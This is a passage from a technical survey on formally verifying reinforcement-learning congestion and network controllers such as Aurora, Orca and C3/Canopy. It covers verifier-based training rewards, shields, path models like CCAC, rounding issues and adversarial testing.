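A counterexample shows an engineer one input on which the controller fails, but not which of the network's thousands of parameters to change. Engineers usually retrain the network, but the new one may fail in the same way or in a different one. Aurora violated the same two requirements after every training episode that Eliyahu and colleagues checked. Researchers have therefore tried using verifiers during training and looked for safe ways to run a network that has failed some checks.

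### Adding a verifier's score to the reward

In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) put a verifier inside the training of Orca, the controller that adjusts a conventional algorithm's congestion window. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who built Reinfier.) The conventional algorithm is TCP Cubic. At regular intervals, Orca's neural network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the sender uses

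window = 2²ᵃ × Cubic's window.

An output of 0 leaves Cubic's window unchanged, 1 makes it four times as large, and −1 cuts it to a quarter.

Orca had two faults. When Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5 percent to the measured delay, Orca sometimes kept its window small and left much of the link unused. In a test without added errors, delay was low and Cubic's window was above 100, but Orca repeatedly cut it below 50 and did not recover for a long time. The second fault resembles the one that whiRL found in Aurora under excellent conditions.

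Yang and colleagues turned these observations into two properties, with queueing delay scaled to between 0 and 1:

- **Performance.** If delay has been at least 0.75 throughout the recent history, the window must not grow. If it has been at most 0.25 throughout, the window must not shrink.
- **Robustness.** An error of up to 5 percent in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1 percent. This is strict, because a 1 percent change in the window corresponds to a change of only about 0.007 in a.

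At each training step, the verifier takes the range of delays named in the property and uses interval bound propagation to find a range for a. It then uses that range to calculate an interval that contains every possible change in the window. The score is the share of this interval that the property permits.

Suppose Cubic's window is 100 packets, the previous window was also 100, and delay is high, so the window must not grow. If the verifier finds that a lies between −0.1 and 0.2, the new window lies between 100 × 2⁻⁰·² ≈ 87.1 and 100 × 2⁰·⁴ ≈ 132.0. The change is then between −12.9 and +32.0, and the score is

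12.9 / (12.9 + 32.0) ≈ 0.29.

If further training moves the range of a to between −0.2 and 0.1, the score rises to about 0.62. An ordinary verifier would return "not proved" before and after this change, so its output would not show the improvement during training.

C3 averages the scores for high and low delay and combines the result with Orca's own reward, which favors high throughput, low delay and low loss:

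(1 − λ) × Orca's reward + λ × verifier's score.

The main experiments use λ = 0.25. Yang and colleagues first posed the problem as maximizing Orca's reward among controllers that provably satisfy the property. That was too hard to solve, so they used this weighted sum instead. Training therefore pushes the controller towards the property but does not guarantee it.

The score is flat at zero whenever the whole interval lies outside the permitted range, although they describe it as a smooth measure of how close the controller is to satisfying the property. In the example, the window grows by 15 to 32 packets when a is between 0.1 and 0.2, and by 248 to 300 when a is between 0.9 and 1. Both score zero, although the first is much closer to acceptable. The score can also rank controllers in the wrong order. A controller that always adds one packet scores 0, while one whose change could be anywhere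 from −50 to +50 scores 0.5.

Interval bounds are often loose, so C3 splits the range of delays into five pieces and checks each separately. The extra calculations make training almost five times slower.

### What one of C3's certificates covers

C3 treats only queueing delay as a range. It fixes the other inputs, such as throughput, loss and smoothed round-trip time, at the values the sender has just measured, and it also fixes Cubic's window and the previous window. A certificate proves that the window would not grow under any recent history of high delays, but only for these fixed values. The measurements change at the next step, so C3 then needs a new certificate.

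The queries in whiRL and diffRL let many or all inputs vary, so a proof covers situations the controller has not encountered. A C3 controller, by contrast, could pass every check in a test run and still break the rule at a throughput the test did not include.

Holding the other inputs fixed also creates input combinations that cannot occur. Smoothed round-trip time includes queueing delay, so if the queue is empty during the check, the verifier combines a short round-trip time with a long queueing delay. Pensieve's linked inputs caused a similar problem.

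The certificates don't cover sequences of decisions. Yang and colleagues explain that covering them would take a model of how the network responds to the sender, which usually requires strong assumptions. A missing certificate doesn't prove a fault, because the interval may be wider than the true range of outputs.

*C3* claims in its introduction to provide a controller and a proof that it satisfies the desired properties, but later acknowledges that training may not produce such a controller. The renamed version, *Canopy*, calls its method "quantitative certification", which is more accurate.

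### How C3 compared with Orca

The results below come from the first version of *C3*, dated December 2024. Yang and colleagues tested the controllers on 22 emulated links. On 18, capacity changed suddenly in artificial patterns, and the other four replayed real-world recordings, including some from commercial mobile networks. At every step, the verifier divided the range of delays into 50 pieces. The first measure is the average share of pieces certified, and the second is the share of steps at which all 50 were certified.

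| Requirement | Pieces certified, C3 | Pieces certified, Orca | Steps fully certified, C3 | C3's steps compared with Orca's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth at high delay | 54–69% | 24–44% | 50–66% | 2.2–3.6 times as many |
| No shrinking at low delay | 67–75% | 14–43% | 62–71% | 1.8–6.5 times as many |

A separately trained C3 controller was fully certified for robustness at 44 to 70 percent of steps, compared with less than 5 percent for Orca.

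C3 did much better than Orca, but about a third to a half of its steps still lacked a full certificate for the performance property. C3 was also trained to raise this score, so the delay and bandwidth measurements are more informative.

With small buffers, C3's 95th-percentile queueing delay was 7 to 38 percent lower than Orca's, and it used slightly more of the available bandwidth. With buffers five times as large, the delay was 29 to 78 percent lower, but on the recorded links C3 used 7.5 percent less bandwidth. Yang and colleagues attribute this lower bandwidth use to the property. Its rule against shrinking the window applies only when delay is low, so C3 reacts to newly available capacity only after a long queue has drained.

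The weight λ controls the same trade-off. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced delay by another 42 percent and bandwidth use by about 10 percent. Measurement errors of up to 5 percent reduced Orca's utilization by as much as 18 percent, and that of the controller trained for robustness by at most 2 percent.

The experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from the verifier and how much from the rule, because Orca was trained without the rule that its window should not grow when delay is high. Yang and colleagues do not compare against a version of Orca that is penalized whenever it actually breaks the rule in training. They do show that tighter bounds helped. When they left the range of delays in one piece, which makes the intervals looser, the resulting controller's 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times as high as with five pieces.

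They also found that Orca's verifier score fell during ordinary training while its reward rose. This is good evidence that the standard reward can lead a controller away from a sensible rule, and that more training with the same reward would not have helped. However, they compared only one selected network of each kind, and the experiments with copies of Aurora show how much separately trained networks can differ.

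### Retraining on counterexamples

Another approach is to feed counterexamples back into training. This is straightforward in supervised learning, where each input has a known correct answer, because the engineer can add the counterexample and its answer to the training data. Ouroboros, a 2023 system that Yang and colleagues mention, generates counterexamples to train verified networks for computer systems, but its search method works only with supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, a counterexample shows that an action was wrong but not which action would have been best.

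Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, avoid the need for a correct answer by changing what the network can distinguish. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. Divide the state space into a small number of boxes.
2. Train the network with the box as its input instead of the exact state, so that it takes the same action everywhere in a box.
3. Use a model checker to test the required properties on the resulting finite system.
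4. If a property fails, split the boxes where it fails into smaller ones and return to step 2.

The smaller boxes let the network learn different actions for states that it previously had to treat alike. The process stops when every property holds, so a successful run ends with a proof, which C3 does not provide. The properties can include liveness as well as safety.

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six classic control tasks, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and report that the controllers earned rewards as good as those of conventionally trained ones. These tasks have few inputs, and their equations give exactly one next state for each state and action. There are no such equations for the Internet, and the number of boxes would also be a problem. Halving a box along both of the car's inputs, position and velocity, gives four smaller boxes, but halving one along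 all 30 of Aurora's inputs would give about a billion.

### Deciding when to stop training

A verifier can also help without changing the training method. Eliyahu and colleagues propose using a list of required properties as an acceptance test and running whiRL during training to see when the controller passes. The earlier results on seven training episodes for Aurora and ten for Pensieve came from this test.

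Neither controller ever passed the full test. A designer who saw the same properties still failing after the first few episodes could stop training and change the reward, or write a rule that overrides the network in the situations where it fails.

If an engineer simulates many versions of a controller and keeps the first one that does well, that version may have done well by chance. A proof does not depend on chance, but it covers only the listed properties and, as diffRL's results for Pensieve showed, only the exact version checked.

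### Choosing among trained networks by how much they disagree

Acceptance tests require someone to specify the right behavior. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), Amir, Maayan and colleagues propose a way to choose a controller without such a specification. They train many networks that differ only in their random starting values and other randomness in training, and keep those that agree with one another over a whole range of inputs.

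The idea is based on the hypothesis that, in an unfamiliar situation, good controllers should make similar decisions while bad ones should go wrong in different ways. This is called the Karenina hypothesis, after the first line of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*.

To compare two networks, the verifier gives both the same input and searches for the largest possible difference between their outputs. Each query checks whether the difference can reach some value, and a binary search narrows down the maximum. diffRL instead gives two copies of one network different inputs. A network's disagreement score is its average maximum difference from all the others. The method removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

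Amir and colleagues applied this method to the 16 copies of Aurora described in the previous section. The first round removed the four worst performers. By the end, the method had removed all nine copies that coped badly with heavy loss and kept three of the seven good ones, including the best of the 16. Three copies chosen at random would all have been good about 6 percent of the time.

The method also discarded four good copies, which matters little if the aim is to find one controller to deploy. The copies it removed also did poorly under other mixes of conditions from the same input range.

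Amir and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with gradient-based search, which is faster. But the search often underestimated how much two networks could disagree, and in most cases it kept networks that performed poorly.

The verifier's precision requires a lot of computation. Each pair of networks needs a series of queries, and 16 networks form 120 pairs, while 100 would form 4,950. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, the longer 2024 version of the same work, reports 24,000 queries for the Aurora experiments, all but 12 of which finished within 12 hours each. It also repeats the Aurora experiment with networks trained on interactions of 400 steps instead of 50, and the method again selected good ones.

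Agreement does not prove that a decision is right. The two-delay controller from the earlier sections, y = 0.6 − p + c, speeds up when delay has just risen. Suppose an engineer compares it with two others:

| Controller | Output | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 − p + c | 1.05 |
| B | 0.5 − p + c | 1.10 |
| C | 0.6 + p − c | 2.05 |

Controllers A and B never differ by more than 0.1, while C differs from A by up to 2 and from B by up to 2.1. The method would remove C, the only controller that responds to rising delay in the right direction.

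The Aurora experiment succeeded even though most of the copies were bad, presumably because they were bad in different ways. If a fault comes from the reward or the training links, most copies may share it, and this method would favor the copies that have it. Checking the surviving networks against a few written requirements would help guard against this.

### Overriding the policy only where the proof fails

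Sometimes no available network passes every check. An operator can still use one if other software corrects its bad decisions. In robotics and control, a program that checks each action against a rule and replaces it if necessary is called a shield.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied shields for simulated robots that must reach a target without hitting anything. They trained more than 250 networks for each of two tasks and examined the best five in detail. On the simpler task, all five completed 100 random trials without a collision, but the verifier found inputs on which each would collide.

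A full shield prevented every collision in the simulations. However, it multiplied the computing time on this task by 31 to 40, because it checked every decision, although it changed fewer than 9 percent of them on average. Corsi and colleagues therefore use verification to find out where the shield is unnecessary:

1. A fast sampling method divides the input space into regions that look safe and regions that look unsafe.
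2. Marabou checks the regions that look safe. If it finds a violation in one, that region counts as unsafe.
3. Another program merges the unsafe regions, of which there can be about 60,000, into fewer and larger ones. Some safe inputs may end up in them, which makes the shield run more often than it needs to but does not weaken the guarantee.
4. When the robot is running, the shield switches on only if the current input lies in an unsafe region.

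On the simpler task, the shield was active for 29 to 45 percent of decisions, and the computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded network. Marabou took about two hours per network, but it had to run only once, before deployment. On the second task, the savings ranged from 21 to 71 percent, but Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou check to save time. The unshielded regions there are therefore only probably safe, based on sampling.

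Nobody appears to have applied this method to a network controller. The shield needs a model of how each action affects the system, which is harder to specify for the Internet than for a robot in a simulated arena. Dividing the input space would also be much harder with Aurora's 30 inputs.

Handwritten rules may be enough to correct some faults. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest using whiRL to find where such rules are needed. An engineer could then add the rules to the transition relation and verify them together with the network. For example, a rule could raise Aurora's sending rate whenever its whole history shows excellent conditions, which takes only a few comparisons to check. But Aurora might still slow down just outside the rule's limits, for instance if latency in one interval were 2 percent above its minimum instead of 1 percent. whiRL 2.0's search for tipping points could help the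 engineer decide how far to extend the rule.

### Checking every action in a packet network

Bilal and colleagues' program for enforcing queue limits, discussed earlier with barrier certificates, checks every action instead of finding out where the policy is safe. The policy can be a neural network, a handwritten rule or even an attacker, because the guarantee concerns only the action the program finally carries out.

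Among the actions that keep every queue within its limit, the program chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal. Suppose a link can send 40 packets per step, and the queue limits require at least 10 packets from queue A and 25 from queue B. If the policy proposes 5 from A and 35 from B, the program changes this to 10 and 30. It does not change a proposal of 12 and 28.

The program can enforce other rules in the same way. One reserves a minimum share of capacity for a protected class of traffic. Another shrinks a queue that passes a warning level by requiring the link to remove more packets from it than could arrive.

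Real equipment complicates these calculations, and Bilal and colleagues allow for several of the difficulties:

- **Old measurements.** If the latest queue reading is two steps old, the program adds the largest number of packets that could have arrived since then and subtracts those it knows it has removed.
- **Imprecise scheduling.** If the equipment reliably delivers only 80 percent of the service that the program requests, the program must request 12.5 packets per step to be sure of removing 10.
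- **Impossible demands.** If the two queues needed 20 and 30 packets removed on the 40-packet link, and the program were not allowed to drop any, no action would satisfy both limits. The program would then choose an action that keeps the shortfall small, report its size and withdraw the guarantee for that step.

Unlike whiRL's proofs, this guarantee does not depend on the neural network's weights or size, so an operator can retrain the policy without verifying it again. But the program has to run at every step and needs trustworthy limits on incoming traffic. Bilal and colleagues tested it in a simulated packet system and left tests on Linux or real hardware to future work.

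The method suits a switch or router, which can measure its own queues. A sender like Aurora could not run the same check because it cannot measure the queues along its path. A program of this kind can also keep a bad policy within set limits without improving it, since it will carry out poor actions as long as they satisfy every rule.

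## What a proof about the network leaves out

A deployed controller includes a neural network and the software that measures the traffic, prepares the neural network's inputs and carries out its decisions, sometimes after changing them. The proofs in the previous sections cover only a neural network, and often it is not the one that the system's designers built.

### Substitute networks

The verified versions of Custard and Aurora are networks retrained with ReLUs instead of tanh functions. They earned similar rewards to the originals, but networks with similar rewards can have different faults, as the copies of Aurora did, so neither a proof nor a counterexample about the ReLU version carries over to the tanh version.

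The simplest remedy is to deploy the ReLU network that the solver checked, if it performs as well as the tanh network. Another is to verify the tanh network directly, which bound-propagation solvers can now attempt. Zangooei and colleagues still used a ReLU version in 2026 because many solvers cannot handle tanh.

Changing file formats can also introduce a difference. Eliyahu and colleagues had to convert DeepRM from one machine-learning library's format to another's before whiRL could read it. An engineer can test such a conversion by running both versions on the same inputs.

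Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one decision to the next, are harder to verify, and whiRL does not support them. Aurora's input covers only the last ten intervals, so those measurements fully determine its next action. A recurrent controller's next action could still depend on something that happened an hour ago. Verifying it would require treating its memory as part of the state, then either covering every value the memory could hold or working out which values can occur.

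### Controllers that choose at random

Pensieve and DeepRM originally output a probability for each action. whiRL's versions always take the top-ranked action instead, which can hide some faults and create others.

Suppose Pensieve gives its top bitrate a 1 percent probability whenever the buffer is nearly empty. A verifier that checks only the top-ranked action would not detect this. If the player sampled its actions from the network's probabilities, it would have a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, chance of choosing the top bitrate at least once in 20 such decisions. A deterministic DeepRM that ranks waiting above starting a large job may never start it. If it instead started the job with a probability of 5 percent at each step, the average wait would be 20 steps.

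A softmax gives every action some probability, so the useful question is how likely a failure is, not whether one is possible. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute an upper limit on this probability:

1. Group nearby states into regions.
2. Use mixed-integer programming to bound each action's score within a region, and convert the scores into bounds on the action's probability.
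3. If the bounds are too far apart, split the region and repeat.
4. Follow the regions that each action can lead to for k steps, and find the highest failure probability that the bounds allow.

Suppose a car's controller scores "accelerate" between 0 and 0.5 and "brake" between 1 and 2 throughout a region. The probability of accelerating is then between 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 and 1/(1 + e⁰·⁵) ≈ 0.38. If a crash required accelerating three times in a row in such regions, its probability would be at most 0.38³, or about 5 percent.

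Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The table shows the lowest limit they obtained for each task.

| Task | Steps | Failure probability at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing (wide range of starts) | 20 | 0 | 33 minutes |
| Avoid hitting the car in front | 7 | 0.031 | 152 minutes |
| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69 minutes |

The limits can be very loose. For the same ball and starting range, one run that used boxes as regions gave a limit of 0.63, although the run in the table proved that the true probability is zero.

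These networks are about as large as those of CMARS, but the tasks have at most four state variables, and an exact equation gives the next state. Aurora has 30 inputs and no such equation. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a method that queries the trained policy for its action probabilities instead of analyzing the neural network, and that has no limit on the number of steps. The method also needs a complete model of the environment.

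Actions can also fail after a deterministic controller has chosen them. Bacci and Parker model this in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where an action can have no effect, or happen twice, with a known probability. An operator could describe an unreliable scheduler this way, but nobody appears to have applied any of these methods to a network controller.

diffRL's proofs about Aurora concern only the mean of its output. Even a proof that the mean is always at least 0.25 in some situation would allow a version that draws its actions at random to slow down in up to 31 percent of its decisions there.

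### Modeling the path as well as the controller

Most of the studies let a controller's measurements vary freely within ranges. This keeps proofs valid but limits which properties an engineer can check. whiRL's model of Aurora has no link capacity, for example, so an engineer cannot check how much of the link Aurora uses. A version of Aurora that always output 0.01 on an idle link would satisfy the property "eventually speed up", but it would need about 2,800 decisions to double its sending rate.

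*Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite approach with CCAC, a tool for handwritten algorithms. CCAC models the network path in detail, so the measurements depend on what the sender transmits. The path has a fixed average rate, a limited buffer and a fixed propagation delay. The solver can also delay packets by up to D seconds, in any pattern that keeps them in order.

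Suppose the rate is one packet per millisecond, D is 20 milliseconds and packets are always waiting. After 100 milliseconds, the path must have delivered between 80 and 100 packets. Within these limits, the solver can simulate Wi-Fi equipment that sends acknowledgements in bursts or an operating system that runs late. The model does not need to assign probabilities to these events.

CCAC uses Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, to search for a delivery pattern on which an algorithm performs badly. It found problems in three algorithms:

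- **AIMD**, the classic scheme that raises its window steadily and halves it after a loss, can send a burst of packets just as it detects heavy losses. The burst causes another loss. Utilization can fall to 50 percent even when the buffer holds twice the data that the link itself can hold in transit.
- **Copa** always uses at least half of the link if one element on the path delays packets irregularly. With several such elements in a row, its utilization can fall almost to zero.
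- **BBR**, which regularly probes for spare bandwidth, can miss bandwidth that is available. Arun and colleagues proposed a fix, which Meta now uses for most of its user-facing traffic according to Arun, in *"Solving" Congestion Control*.

The limits on the path are essential. Arun and colleagues report that early versions of their model allowed network behavior that no algorithm could handle. If a link's rate could change arbitrarily, for example, no sender could guarantee useful performance. whiRL's model of Aurora lets the measurements change almost arbitrarily, which helps explain why its requirements concern how Aurora reacts to certain measurements, not how well it performs.

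### What it would take to join the two

No published tool appears to combine a learned policy with a path model like CCAC's, although Arashloo worked on both CCAC and diffRL. In principle, one query could contain a copy of the policy for each decision, with the path's constraints linking consecutive copies. A ReLU network could be encoded alongside the path model because both are piecewise linear.

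Aurora's rate change is a problem because it multiplies the current rate by a factor that depends on the output, and both are unknown. Dividing the output range into small intervals could get around this. If the output lies between 0.9 and 1, the new rate is between 1.0225 and 1.025 times the old one, and both limits are linear in the old rate. After ten such decisions, the upper limit on the rate would be only about 2.5 percent above the lower one. But each interval adds another case for the solver to check. The ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged would need similar treatment.

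Time is a bigger difficulty. CCAC always finished its linear queries with fewer than 20 time steps, and it uses only one to three steps per propagation delay. With one step per measurement interval, Aurora's ten-interval history would take up more than half of the run. A version of Aurora with a history of two or three intervals would fit better. Even at three steps per propagation delay, CCAC can determine a queueing delay only to within about a third of the propagation delay, while whiRL's definition of excellent conditions depends on differences of 1 percent. With such coarse measurements, the solver could choose inputs so freely that many counterexamples would be spurious.

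Designers could instead choose inputs that suit the path model. Arun describes a standard set of signals and shows that if any congestion control algorithm can meet the desired performance requirements, so can one that sets its rate from these signals alone. A learned controller with these inputs might be easier to verify, though the result does not guarantee that training would find a good one.

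### Other senders on the same link

None of the proofs for Aurora covers competition between senders, and Aurora's design could make that competition unfair. Its inputs do not include its own sending rate, and its output changes that rate by a percentage. If two copies share a link and always record identical measurements, they change their rates by the same percentage, so a copy that starts nine times as fast as the other stays nine times as fast. Both copies could still satisfy all four of whiRL's requirements.

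AIMD avoids this problem because it adds a fixed amount. If two AIMD senders start at rates of 90 and 10, both add 5 and then both halve, they end at 47.5 and 7.5. The gap shrinks from 80 to 40 and keeps shrinking with each cycle. In practice, two copies of Aurora would record slightly different measurements, so their shares could drift in either direction.

CCAC does not cover competition between senders either. Arun and colleagues tried to model several senders, but the constraints became nonlinear and Z3 could not solve them. Arun later reported a proof by hand that every handwritten algorithm of the time designed to keep delay within limits can starve a sender, leaving it with almost none of the link, on paths that are common on the Internet. In the proof, starvation results from delay convergence, a property that looks desirable. Learned controllers that aim for low delay should be checked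 for starvation too.

### Thresholds and override rules

whiRL counts network conditions as excellent only if the latency ratio is at most 1.01. On a path with a minimum latency of 20 milliseconds, this allows 0.2 milliseconds of extra delay. Ordinary variation of half a millisecond raises the ratio to 1.025, which takes the connection outside the proof even though most operators would still call it excellent. Eliyahu and colleagues admit that their choice of constants was "fairly ad hoc".

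whiRL 2.0's search for tipping points replaces some guesses with measured limits. diffRL's comparisons need fewer thresholds, but someone still has to choose the size of the shift and the tolerance. *AutoSpec* (2024) presents a framework that generates requirements automatically, and its developers report better results than with requirements from experts. Zangooei and colleagues point out that it suits supervised learning, which has the labeled data that reinforcement learning lacks.

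If a system has rules that override the neural network, a counterexample may describe an action that the full system would block. A property proved of the network may also fail in the full system. Suppose a solver proves that Aurora always speeds up on an idle link, and the operator adds a cap on its rate. The proof remains correct for the network, but a sender at the cap will never speed up. Orca has a similar complication, because its conventional algorithm keeps adjusting the congestion window between the neural network's decisions.

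Verifying such rules together with the network works only if the formula for the rules matches the code that implements them. Arun and colleagues draw the same distinction between algorithm and code for handwritten algorithms. Checking an implementation can establish that it halves its window after a loss, but not that halving is the right response. CCAC checks only the algorithm, so checking the code requires other tools. A proof about a learned policy likewise assumes that the software computes the policy's inputs correctly.

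### Rounding and software errors

Solvers usually model the network using exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds the result of each calculation. The standard 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. If the exact output is a billionth above zero, the computed output could be zero or negative, and Aurora would not speed up even though the solver had proved it would.

An engineer who needs a positive output can allow for rounding errors by asking the solver to prove that the output is at least 0.001. In a network with a few dozen neurons and inputs of moderate size, rounding errors should be much smaller than that. A controller that picks the highest-scoring action needs a margin between the top two scores, but that margin disappears near a boundary between actions. Rounding could change the choice there, which is serious if the boundary separates 3 blocks of radio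 capacity from 29, as in CMARS.

Operators may compress a network by storing its weights as small integers. This changes the function the network computes, so engineers need to verify the compressed version. Eliyahu and colleagues note that researchers have extended some solvers to such networks.

Proof checkers like the one Desmartin and colleagues built guard against solver bugs, but a checked proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic does not rule out rounding errors in the deployed network.

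Programs that check actions at run time depend on their own software being correct. Bilal and colleagues prove their guarantees on paper, but they list the solver, the packet-handling software, and the code that turns settings into constraints as trusted but unverified. They also suggest measuring how much of the requested service the equipment delivers and setting the limit near the bottom of the observed range, such as at the 1st percentile, minus a safety margin. A measured limit can still fail when conditions change.

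### Testing the running system

Tests on a running system also cover rounding, override rules and the code that prepares the inputs. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, train a second reinforcement learning agent to make a congestion controller perform badly. The controllers send real packets over an emulated link. The adversary gets more reward as the controller uses less of the link, but is penalized if queueing delay falls below its usual level. Without this penalty, the adversary could lower utilization by making the controller more cautious.

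In one test, the adversary altered the controller's estimate of the lowest round-trip time by up to 50 percent. Utilization fell by about 3 percentage points for Canopy (formerly C3) and 8 for Orca, compared with 11 for TCP Vegas and 15 for BBR, which are handwritten controllers.

In the other test, the adversary varied the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second. Chen and colleagues trained one adversary against each of six controllers and then tried every adversary on every controller. The table gives the percentage of the link that each controller used. In the baseline, the bandwidth changed at random under the same limits.

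| Controller | Baseline | Adversary trained against it | Worst of the six adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 |
| TCP Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| TCP Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| TCP LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are generally more robust than handwritten ones, and they attribute this to faster and more precise reactions to changes in bandwidth. In the last column, the two learned controllers lose 7 and 12 points, while the handwritten ones lose 17 to 30.

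The advantage is less clear in the middle column, where Cubic loses 8 points and Orca loses 10. For four of the six controllers, an adversary trained against a different controller did more damage than the one trained against that controller. The search therefore missed bad cases that other adversaries found, and there may be worse ones that none of them found. Orca's average queueing delay also rose from 13 to 62 milliseconds under its own adversary, which utilization does not measure.

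The result also applies to a particular kind of learned controller, one that adjusts the window of a conventional algorithm, as Orca and Canopy both do. Chen and colleagues did not test Aurora, which has no such algorithm underneath. They did not measure fairness between senders either, but they cite an earlier evaluation by Giacomoni and colleagues in which controllers trained by reinforcement learning often shared links unfairly.

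The adversary is also useful for training. After Chen and colleagues retrained Orca on the difficult bandwidth patterns, its utilization under attack rose from 85.5 to 91.7 percent, and its performance on ordinary links changed by less than 1 percent. Retraining on counterexamples is practical in reinforcement learning because the reward takes the place of a known correct action.

Live traffic offers more variety than any emulator, but Arun points out that an operator can see what a controller did on someone else's network path without knowing what it should have done. Averages over many users can also hide failures that affect only a few.

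Another approach is to approximate the neural network with a decision tree, as the tool Metis does for networking controllers. An engineer can read a small tree, and a program can check each of its branches. But a proof about the tree does not cover inputs on which the neural network acts differently, and those may be the unusual ones. If the tree performs well enough, the operator can deploy it instead of the neural network, so that the proof applies to the controller in use.
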